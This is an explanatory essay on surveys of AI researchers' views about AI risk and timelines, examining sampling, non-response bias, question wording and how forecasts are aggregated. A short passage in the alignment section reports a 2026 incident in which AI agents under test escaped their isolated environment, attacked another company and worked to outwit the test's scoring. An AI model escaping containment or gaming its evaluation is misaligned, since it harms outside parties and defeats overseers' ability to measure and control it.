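# Surveys of AI researchers on safety and governance, and what they imply for the case for alignment work

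## The surveys and the decision they are used for

In surveys of AI researchers, people who build or study artificial intelligence give their opinion on how fast the technology will advance, how much harm it could do, which research deserves more effort and how governments should respond. Such surveys date back to at least 2009. The longest-running is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a questionnaire that Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has sent out four times since 2016.

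People most often quote the surveys' result on the worst outcomes. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, 51% of respondents in the latest round put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more. In conversation, people shorten this to "half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe". A doctoral student in machine learning who hears this might ask whether it is a reason to drop her current topic and work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend.

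It might be, but the sentence alone is not enough to show that. It describes half of the people who answered, and they answered particular wordings. Their opinion also has to reflect the actual danger, and not just the mood of their field. Even if everyone agreed on 10%, she would still not know whether one more person working on alignment would reduce the danger. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, make this last point about forecasts in general: knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. She would have a strong reason to work on a 1% risk that a few hundred people could halve, but a reason to choose another career if the risk were 10% and no research could reduce it.

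In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace uses the answers to show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. She writes that people have often assumed nobody in the field does, which would reassure the public if it were true. She treats the probabilities themselves as rough estimates, and sees them more as a reason to study the problem closely than to act on the exact figures. The student has a much stronger use of the survey in mind, and most of the difficulty is in getting from Grace's use to that one.

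### Alignment, safety research and high-level machine intelligence

An incident in July 2026 shows what an alignment failure can look like. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. OpenAI wanted to measure what the agents could do, but they pursued the score instead. Some writers define alignment more broadly. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026), includes human values as well as human intentions, and asks whether a system will keep respecting both as it grows more capable.

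Most surveys use the category of AI safety research, which is broader than alignment research. It includes any research that aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI rather than to raise its capabilities. Much of it has nothing to do with alignment. For example, a chatbot that helps a user design a virus on request is doing what the user intends, but research on how to make it refuse is still safety research. So is work on image classifiers that a sticker on a road sign cannot fool.

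In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues told respondents that AI safety meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Only the last of these is alignment in the narrow sense. A researcher who calls for more safety research after reading that description may be thinking of more robust classifiers and have no view on alignment.

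Most of ESPAI's forecasts are about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without a major disruption. This is a higher bar than most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues, for instance, define AGI as a system that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level. Readers who treat HLMI dates as AGI dates will therefore think respondents expect AGI later than they do.

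HLMI also appears in one of the risk questions. In every round since 2016, AI Impacts has asked how good or bad the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity would be, giving human extinction as an example of an extremely bad result. The 51% comes from separate questions about future advances in AI generally, which did not require respondents to imagine machines that outperform people at everything.

### From the first polls to the panels of 2026

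Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that they wanted to find out how opinion was distributed, because some people feared that superintelligent machines would arrive within a few decades while others ignored the subject or took it for science fiction.

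ESPAI began in 2016 by surveying researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Most questions concerned dates, but the organisers also showed respondents an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the dangers of highly advanced AI, and asked whether it identified an important problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the results and was, according to AI Impacts, the 16th most discussed paper in the world that year.

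In 2019 Zhang and colleagues shifted the focus from forecasting dates to governance and ethics, and compared their respondents' views on safety research with those of the 2016 respondents. The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to state their own opinions and guess their colleagues'. ESPAI ran again in 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical so that answers could be compared across rounds, but in 2023 it expanded the list of venues from two to six.

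Many new surveys have appeared since 2025, and their methods differ considerably. A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, according to team member Karanam. Respondents could name any worry, whereas ESPAI asks for the probability of a stated outcome. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on long interviews with 25 people about whether AI might soon do AI research itself. In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of AI experts in the United States with those of the American public.

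The Forecasting Research Institute moved further away from the one-off questionnaire with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered questions in repeated waves since 2025. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek, the institute collects specific, quantified predictions from experts, practised forecasters and members of the public, then measures how accurate the predictions were. No other project named here includes this check.

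In July 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of more than 270 experts. Respondents also judged who should deal with each risk and who had the means to do so. Axios covered the study in *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Sandle (2026) reported a new poll in November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

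| Survey | Run by | Fieldwork | Population | Respondents | Response rate | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert polls | Müller and Bostrom, Oxford | 2012–13 | AI experts | – | – | 2014 (short version), 2016 |
| ESPAI 2016 | AI Impacts | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat above that of 2023 | 2017 (preprint), 2018 (journal) |
| Ethics and governance survey | Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machine-learning researchers | – | – | 2021 |
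| ESPAI 2022 | AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | – | Blog post, then October 2025 (journal) |
| ESPAI 2023 | AI Impacts | October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | January 2024 (preprint), October 2025 (journal) |
| ESPAI 2024 | AI Impacts | December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | September 2026 |
| UCL survey | University College London | – | AI researchers in over 90 countries | Over 4,000 | 4% | 2025 |
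| Interviews on automated AI research | – | August–September 2025 | Researchers with work or views on the subject | 25 | 14% | March 2026 |
| Risk prioritisation study | MIT AI Risk Initiative | – | International AI experts | Over 270 | – | July 2026 |

For the interviews on automated AI research, the organisers found seven people through the research literature, eight through conference workshops and ten through referrals and professional contacts. The figures for ESPAI 2024 come from Portfolio's news report, not from AI Impacts' own paper. According to that report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 answers, which gives the 10% response rate. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which cannot be right, since the same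 page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

Size is a poor guide to a survey's value, because adding more self-selected respondents doesn't make them a sample of AI researchers. The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted ESPAI question about existential risk. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend, along with differences in wording, answer format and date.

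### How old the answers are

AI Impacts collected the answers for ESPAI 2024 in December 2024 and published them 21 months later, in September 2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened between those dates. Within days of publication, either before or after, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. The 1,580 respondents gave their answers before any of these events.

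Opinion can change a lot in less time than that. Grace and colleagues report that in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The 51% therefore describes opinion in late 2024. The direction of the public debate suggests that the same people would give higher figures today, but this is a guess.

Journal dates make the problem worse. The answers collected in October 2023 appeared in a preprint in January 2024, but the journal version is dated October 2025, so citing it by that year makes the opinions look two years more recent than they are. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated that survey as the most recent large one. It was the most recent one in print, but the next round's answers had been collected more than a year earlier and were still unpublished.

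The delay helps answer one objection. In September 2026, several AI researchers had just warned publicly of human extinction, so a sceptic could suspect that any poll showing concern merely echoed the headlines. Portfolio replies that the respondents had answered long before those warnings.

### Surveys and open letters

People also cite open letters as evidence that AI researchers are worried. The best known is a one-sentence statement from 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* names the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also lists Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. A more recent letter, "Pacing the Frontier", dates from July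 2026.

A signed letter shows how many people endorsed it, but not how many read it and chose not to sign. Five hundred signatures could come from six hundred readers or sixty thousand. With a survey, the number of people who didn't respond is known, even though their views are not. AI Impacts, for example, wrote to 19,874 addresses and heard from 2,052 people. A signature also doesn't show how large the signer thinks a risk is. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign the same sentence in good conscience.

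Letters provide some information that the surveys lack, because they name their signatories. ESPAI probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. It is therefore useful to know that the heads of those companies signed the 2023 statement, although their signatures don't show what share of their staff would have signed too.

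Statements by individuals have the same limit, and in 2026 they were easy to confuse with survey results. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) took its figure from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. The median answer to ESPAI's general question in 2024 was also 10%, but that question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment. The non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big laboratories, one of whom, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented and that the people who agreed to talk were mostly those with something to say. Irving's estimate is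 worth considering because he has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but twelve interviews chosen this way cannot show how many of his former colleagues share it.

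## Choosing whom to ask, and checking who answered

Palisade Research found its twelve interviewees through people it already knew. A survey of AI researchers in general needs a list of them, but nobody keeps one, because machine learning has no licence to practise and no professional register. Survey organisers therefore build their own lists, usually from the names on papers, and invite the people on them. Statisticians call such a list a sampling frame.

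Some researchers never get onto the invitation list, and many who are invited don't answer. If those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, the survey's result will be wrong. This error is called non-response bias.

### Where the names come from

AI Impacts writes to every author it can find from a fixed set of venues. For ESPAI 2024, it wrote to people who had published in 2023 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, describes NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the top tier and the other two conferences as half a step below, with a wider range of topics. This rule's great advantage is that outsiders can check it, since nobody at AI Impacts has to decide who counts as an expert. The choice among these venues also seems to matter little. When Grace and colleagues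 went from two venues to six in 2023, authors from the four new venues held similar opinions to authors from the original two.

All six are technical venues, though. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts still leaves out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. AI Impacts will never invite a researcher who studies discrimination by hiring software and publishes only at those conferences, or an engineer who trains large models and publishes nothing.

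For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), the University College London team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues) used a much broader list. They drew it from arXiv, a repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The list covered papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. These 43,325 papers had 165,226 authors, and the team wrote to 99,516 of them, chosen at random.

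Their list includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. A quarter of the respondents did not describe their job as mostly involving AI. That breadth helps with questions about AI's effects on jobs or privacy, but is less obviously useful for asking how hard alignment is. The team chose the repository partly because researchers in companies and the public sector post there too, yet 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The questionnaire was available only in English. Of the respondents who gave a country, 8% were in China, which looks low given how much AI research China produces.

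For its 2025 comparison of experts with the American public, the Pew Research Center surveyed people living in the United States who had been authors or presenters at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024, and 1,013 of them responded. Depending on the conference, this selection method can include people who have never built an AI system. Pew's results also can't represent the field worldwide, because the survey covered only one country.

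The Forecasting Research Institute invites people to join its panel, LEAP. Inviting people lets an organiser include company staff or policy specialists whom a list of authors would miss. The same people also answer repeatedly, so a change between waves is more likely to be a real change of mind than a change in who responded. The drawback is that the result depends on whom the organiser considers an expert. This matters most when experts disagree widely, as LEAP's do. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the panel gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, while another quarter gave only 30%. The median can therefore depend a good deal on how many people the organiser invited from each camp.

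The survey at the Harvard event of March 2026 drew its respondents from the audience of an evening talk, not from a list. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his subject was his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 129 filled in the questionnaire before he spoke. This 72% response rate is several times higher than any survey of AI authors has achieved, but it offers almost no protection against bias, because the audience had selected themselves by choosing to attend. The respondents' median risk estimate was already about 50% before the talk.

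A comparison in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how strong this selection can be. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, 93% had agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Age and timing may explain some of the gap, since only four of the 89 were undergraduates and AI had advanced between the two surveys. Familiarity with the subject doesn't seem to explain the high risk estimates, because people who had heard little about it arrived with much the same estimates as people who knew it well.

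### How AI Impacts recruits its respondents

After listing the authors, AI Impacts looks for their email addresses. Matching names to addresses must be error-prone, because in 2024 AI Impacts had to remove 472 replies, nearly a quarter of the total, that came from people it had invited by mistake.

It announces the survey in advance and then writes to each person individually. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. This was meant to keep opinions about risk from influencing who opened the survey, so that researchers who find talk of extinction silly would not be put off and those who are frightened would not be especially drawn to answer. A suspicious recipient could still follow the invitation's links to earlier rounds, although Grace says that the linked pages don't emphasize extinction.

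Respondents receive $50 each, which Grace says comes to about $100,000. AI Impacts also sends many reminders, which seem to account for much of its response rate. In 2022, 8% to 9% of recipients responded to invitations under various logos, compared with the roughly 17% that AI Impacts reaches after several reminders.

Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so that AI Impacts can ask about many subjects without taking much more than 15 minutes of anyone's time. It also gives different random groups different versions of the extinction question. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw a standard question in 2023 answered it, and even the most-skipped question was answered by 90%. Some readers have therefore been mistaken in concluding, from the small numbers beside individual questions, that most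 people skipped them.

After the 2023 survey closed, AI Impacts looked up public details about many of the people who had not taken part and compared them with those who had. Women responded at only about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. They made up only about a tenth of the population, so their low response rate can't have shifted the totals far. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher risk estimates, so fuller participation by this group would have raised the risk figures.

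The London team did less to recruit respondents. It paid nothing, sent two reminders and closed the survey after a month. By then 7,595 people had started the questionnaire and 5,318 had completed it, and the team analysed 4,260 of these. It reports a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started. Grace compares her own 15% for 2023 with 4% for the London survey, but her 15% includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4% includes only those whose answers the team analysed. It is fairer to compare the share of people contacted who finished the survey, which was 14% for AI Impacts in 2023 and 5.3% for the London team. AI Impacts still did much better, but the gap is smaller than in Grace's comparison.

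Grace also complains that the London team apparently discarded a fifth of its completed questionnaires and did not explain how it chose its population. The 2026 paper does explain the population, and it says the team kept only completed surveys from people who had agreed to a consent form. If that accounts for the missing fifth, about a thousand people finished the questionnaire without consenting, which is odd.

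None of these response rates is unusual. Grace cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%, with a rate closer to 10% likely for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. O'Donovan and colleagues note that another survey of AI scientists, by Bao and colleagues, got 8%. A 10% response rate would be plenty if people's opinions didn't affect whether they answered.

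### What a 10% response rate allows

In ESPAI 2024, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and we can work out how wrong that headline figure could be. For brevity, we call these respondents "worried", although a person can answer 10% without feeling worried.

Suppose AI Impacts had written to 100 people, ten had replied, and about five of those were worried. The true share of worried people among all 100 could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the other 90 is worried, to about 95%, if all of them are. The range is this wide because it assumes nothing about the people who didn't reply. The usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of only about 2.5 percentage points for the 1,489 people who, according to Portfolio, answered the question. That margin would be right if they were a random draw from the list, but they chose to answer.

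The mistaken invitations hardly change the response rate. If AI Impacts wrongly addressed the same proportion of the whole list as of the people who replied, about 15,300 of the 19,874 invitations went to the right people. Of those people, 1,580 took part, which is still about 10%.

To get a narrower range, one has to assume something about who replies. If worried people were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else, and *p* is the share of respondents who are worried, then

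true share = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.51 and *k* = 2, this is 0.51 / (0.51 + 0.98), or about 34%. The table applies the formula to other values of *k* and adds the response rates each value would require, given that 10% of all invitees replied.

| Worried people's chance of replying, relative to others | Response rate among the worried | Response rate among others | True share who are worried |
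|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 7.6% | 15.1% | 68% |
| The same | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Twice as high | 14.9% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Five times as high | 29.6% | 5.9% | 17% |
| Ten times as high | 54.1% | 5.4% | 9% |

The bottom row is very hard to believe. It would require more than half of all worried researchers to have answered an email that didn't mention their worry, while only one in twenty of their colleagues did. A ratio of two to one, with 15% of one group and 7.5% of the other replying, is much more plausible. Response rates can differ without anybody intending it, as when women's fell a third below the average. If the true ratio is between one half and two, then between a third and two-thirds of the people on AI Impacts' list are worried. Even a third is enough to show that concern isn't confined to a fringe, but the range is too wide to show that half of them are concerned, which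 is how people usually quote the result.

### Evidence that the bias is smaller than that

AI Impacts has several reasons to think the distortion is modest, most of them from the 2023 survey. That year, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey. If researchers who disliked the subject had been leaving in protest, more should have left once they saw the questions about extinction. Grace calculates that the median risk estimate would still have been 5%, the figure AI Impacts reported for most versions of the question, even if the 5% who left and the 5% who skipped the last extinction question were the least concerned people in the sample.

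She also argues that since few people dropped out after seeing the questions, few are likely to have stayed away because they guessed what the questions would be. About 15% of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything, but they could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

A better test uses a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, are unlikely to have taken the survey to register their fear of AI. Their median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

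The same question helps address the suspicion that safety researchers were heavily over-represented in the survey. Grace thinks they probably are more likely to take part, and a few have written to her to check that colleagues interested in safety had received invitations. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, and nearly all safety researchers would choose that answer. If the share was the same in 2024, and all of those people were among the 51% who were worried, removing them would leave 45% of the remaining respondents worried. So even a large over-representation would have a limited effect on the total.

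AI Impacts' reputation doesn't seem to have affected the results either. In 2016 hardly anyone had heard of the project, yet the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. In 2022 Grace tried different logos and affiliations on the invitations, including Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and none, and found no systematic difference in response rates. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

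All this makes it unlikely that committed safety advocates produced the 5% median. Other biases are still possible, because even the respondents who had thought little about AI risk chose to answer. Someone who considers discussing the future of AI a waste of time can ignore an email about "the future of AI progress" even if it doesn't mention extinction. Sarma and colleagues raise a related concern, that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. A researcher who believes AI will become extremely powerful may well give higher probabilities to both very good and very bad outcomes. An invitation that doesn't mention risk could still attract more of these researchers, and asking respondents how much they had thought about AI risk wouldn't reveal this bias.

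Comparing the sex and education of respondents and non-respondents also doesn't settle whether the two groups hold similar views on AI. Two men of the same age with degrees from the same university can disagree completely about AI, and only one of them may have answered the survey.

The reassuring checks are also about the median in 2023, while the popular claim is about the share of respondents who answered 10% or more in 2024. People tend to give round numbers, and the 2024 median was 10%. When 51% of respondents are at or above a threshold, removing a small number of them is enough to bring the share below half. The claim that a large minority of AI authors see a risk of at least 10% would hold under much more bias than the claim that half of them do.

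A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2023 results, suggested that instead of paying $50 to everyone who responds from a list of 20,000, AI Impacts could pick perhaps 4,000 people at random and offer them $100 each. There would be fewer answers, but if the higher payment persuaded a much larger proportion to take part, they would better represent the whole list. Grace similarly proposes paying some respondents much more than $50 and estimating what difference it makes. If people who need more persuading give the same answers as everyone else, non-response is less of a worry.

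### Why Thomas Dietterich declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He liked some of the other questions, but he would rather see researchers assess each risk carefully than ask people to guess how much to worry, and he doubted that most respondents were doing any careful analysis.

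A vague invitation cannot prevent a refusal like Dietterich's, because he objected to the questions themselves. His remark that they were slanted "as in previous years" suggests that he already knew the survey series. The article doesn't report what probability of extinction he would have given, but researchers who refuse on these grounds seem unlikely to give high ones on average.

In the same article, Grace defended the choice of subject and answered suspicions about AI Impacts' links to effective altruism, a movement some of whose funders support work on AI risk. She addressed non-response later, in the survey's FAQ, where she accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions and says she knows of a few cases. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only twelve did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences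 they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or a loss of attention to other problems. Grace roughly estimates from this that 10% of non-respondents refused for such reasons, though she suspects the figure is too high, and she argues that the effect would be small in any case.

The arithmetic supports her on the size of the effect. If 10% of non-respondents in 2024 refused for such reasons and none of them would have given a risk of 10% or more, while the rest think like the respondents, the share of worried researchers falls from 51% to about 46%. If 30% of non-respondents refused for such reasons, it falls to about 37%. Twelve answers are too few to show which case is closer to the truth, especially since people annoyed by a survey may not stop to explain why.

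Some researchers who dislike the questions still answer them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and regretted it afterwards because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard. If she is right, much of the non-response has little to do with opinions about extinction, but it could still leave the sample short of experienced researchers.

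### The missing staff of frontier companies

ESPAI probably under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. These companies now publish little at ESPAI's six venues, presumably because their results have become too valuable to share. ESPAI 2024 invited only researchers who had published at those venues in 2023. Payments and reminders could not add anyone else to the sample, and even the bounds of 5% and 95% don't account for people who were never invited.

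There is some evidence that researchers at frontier laboratories think differently from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed only 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, but found that the academics were more sceptical than people at frontier laboratories about the possibility of explosive growth once AI can do AI research. According to Portfolio, LEAP's median expert also expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Surveys that reach few people from those companies may therefore give later dates for advanced AI than company staff would give.

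It is harder to say whether their absence raises or lowers the risk estimates. Someone who expects a company's product to cause a catastrophe might never take a job there, or might take one to work on safety. In ESPAI 2023, the median risk estimate was at least 5% among both industry and academic respondents. But "industry" there means people at any company who still publish at these conferences, and they may have little in common with a team training a secret model.

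The missing frontier researchers are probably too few to change the overall result much. If 2,000 were missing from a list of 20,000, and all of them put the risk at 10% or more, including them would raise the share who do so from 51% to about 55%. If none did, the share would fall to about 46%. Their absence matters more because of what they know. They work with models that outsiders haven't seen yet, and they can observe whether methods for controlling them work. An academic who has used only the public models may answer just as honestly, and ESPAI counts that answer equally, but it rests on older evidence.

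## Wording the questions

The answers AI Impacts received depended on how it worded its questions, and surveying every AI researcher, including the missing frontier staff, would not have changed that. In ESPAI 2024, according to Portfolio, respondents gave an even chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be possible by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of labour (FAOL) instead, the date was 2098, 56 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same event.

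Psychologists call it a framing effect when a question's wording or format changes people's answers, even though the thing they are judging stays the same.

### Every task or every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to outperform human workers at every task, whereas full automation of labor (FAOL) requires all occupations to be "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do them better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption."

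Jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do everything a plumber does, including ordering parts and calming upset customers. FAOL should therefore follow HLMI with little or no delay. If anything, HLMI should come later, because it also covers tasks that aren't part of any job. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the two forecasts surprising for much the same reason, and it has appeared in every round of the survey.

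| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Different people gave the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question. So nobody contradicted themselves, but because AI Impacts assigns its questions at random, the FAOL group is unlikely to have been more cautious by chance.

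Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but point out two differences in how the questions were asked. AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The FAOL group also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of such an occupation will probably give a late date for all jobs together. The HLMI group had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks, even though the definition of HLMI covers all tasks.

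If that is the reason, the FAOL answers could be the more careful ones. But other answers in the same survey are hard to reconcile with a gap of several decades between HLMI and FAOL. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate how likely machines were to become vastly better than humans at all professions within the next thirty years. The median answer was 60%. Being vastly better at every profession is a stricter condition than FAOL, yet the FAOL date that year was 69 years after the HLMI date.

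The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents expect humanity to build machines better than people at everything and then leave them mostly idle for generations, while AI systems keep doing AI research. He suspected they were choosing not to think about it too hard.

AI Impacts told respondents to disregard adoption when forecasting FAOL, but Sarma and colleagues misread the question and write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists studying AI forecasts made this mistake, some respondents hurrying through a 15-minute questionnaire probably did too. That may partly explain the long delay, since companies and laws change slowly.

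Neither 2042 nor 2098 can therefore be taken on its own as the year when researchers expect machines to overtake people. The changes between rounds are easier to trust, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same. Since 2022, the HLMI date has moved 18 years earlier and the FAOL date 66 years.

In an October 2026 poll that used a looser definition, 22.3% of 103 researchers said that artificial general intelligence already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The news site Cybernews, which ran the poll, defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This definition leaves out physical work and doesn't require the system to be cheaper than a human or better at everything. The poll was small and took place almost two years after ESPAI 2024, so the definition is only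 one possible reason their results differ.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, the other half estimate how likely HLMI is within a given number of years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used 10, 20 and 40 years for this question.

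Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers in both formats, but the respondents as a group didn't. In 2023, those who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, and those who named probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

One likely reason is that each format contains a hint. Respondents asked to name the year in which HLMI becomes 10% likely may feel that it should be fairly soon, while those asked how likely HLMI is within ten years can give a very small number.

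The 17-year gap between the question formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The shift still seems to be real, because even the longer 2023 forecast, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

AI Impacts also estimated timelines indirectly. It asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same pace. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years from asking directly about HLMI and far below the 93 years from asking about FAOL.

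### From three answers to one date

The published dates are not averages of years that respondents wrote down. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them, using a family of curves called gamma distributions. It then averages the curves of all respondents. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability on respondent *i*'s curve that HLMI exists by year *t*, the combined forecast for *n* respondents is

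*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *n*,

and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. His reanalysis of the 2023 data comes with open-source code, so others can try different choices.

The choice of curve can shift the estimate of when FAOL becomes 50% likely by decades. Suppose a respondent gives FAOL a 4% chance within 10 years, 9% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma curve can match all three answers to within half a percentage point, and it reaches 50% after about 155 years. A log-normal curve, another common choice, matches them just as well but reaches 50% after about 240 years.

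This problem especially affects the FAOL dates. In 2023 the combined date was 93 years away, but the fixed-years format usually stopped at 50 years. For anyone who gave less than 50% at that point, the formula determines the date when the probability reaches 50%. Gamma curves also rise towards 100%, so they cannot represent the opinion that FAOL may never happen.

The way organisers combine answers also affects the headline date. Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 95%, a 40% and a 30% chance of arriving by 2045. The mean is 55%, so the averaged forecast reaches 50% before 2045, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. The median is 40%, which would put the headline date after 2045. Either method is defensible, but a reader who sees only "researchers expect HLMI by 2045" can't tell which one the organisers used.

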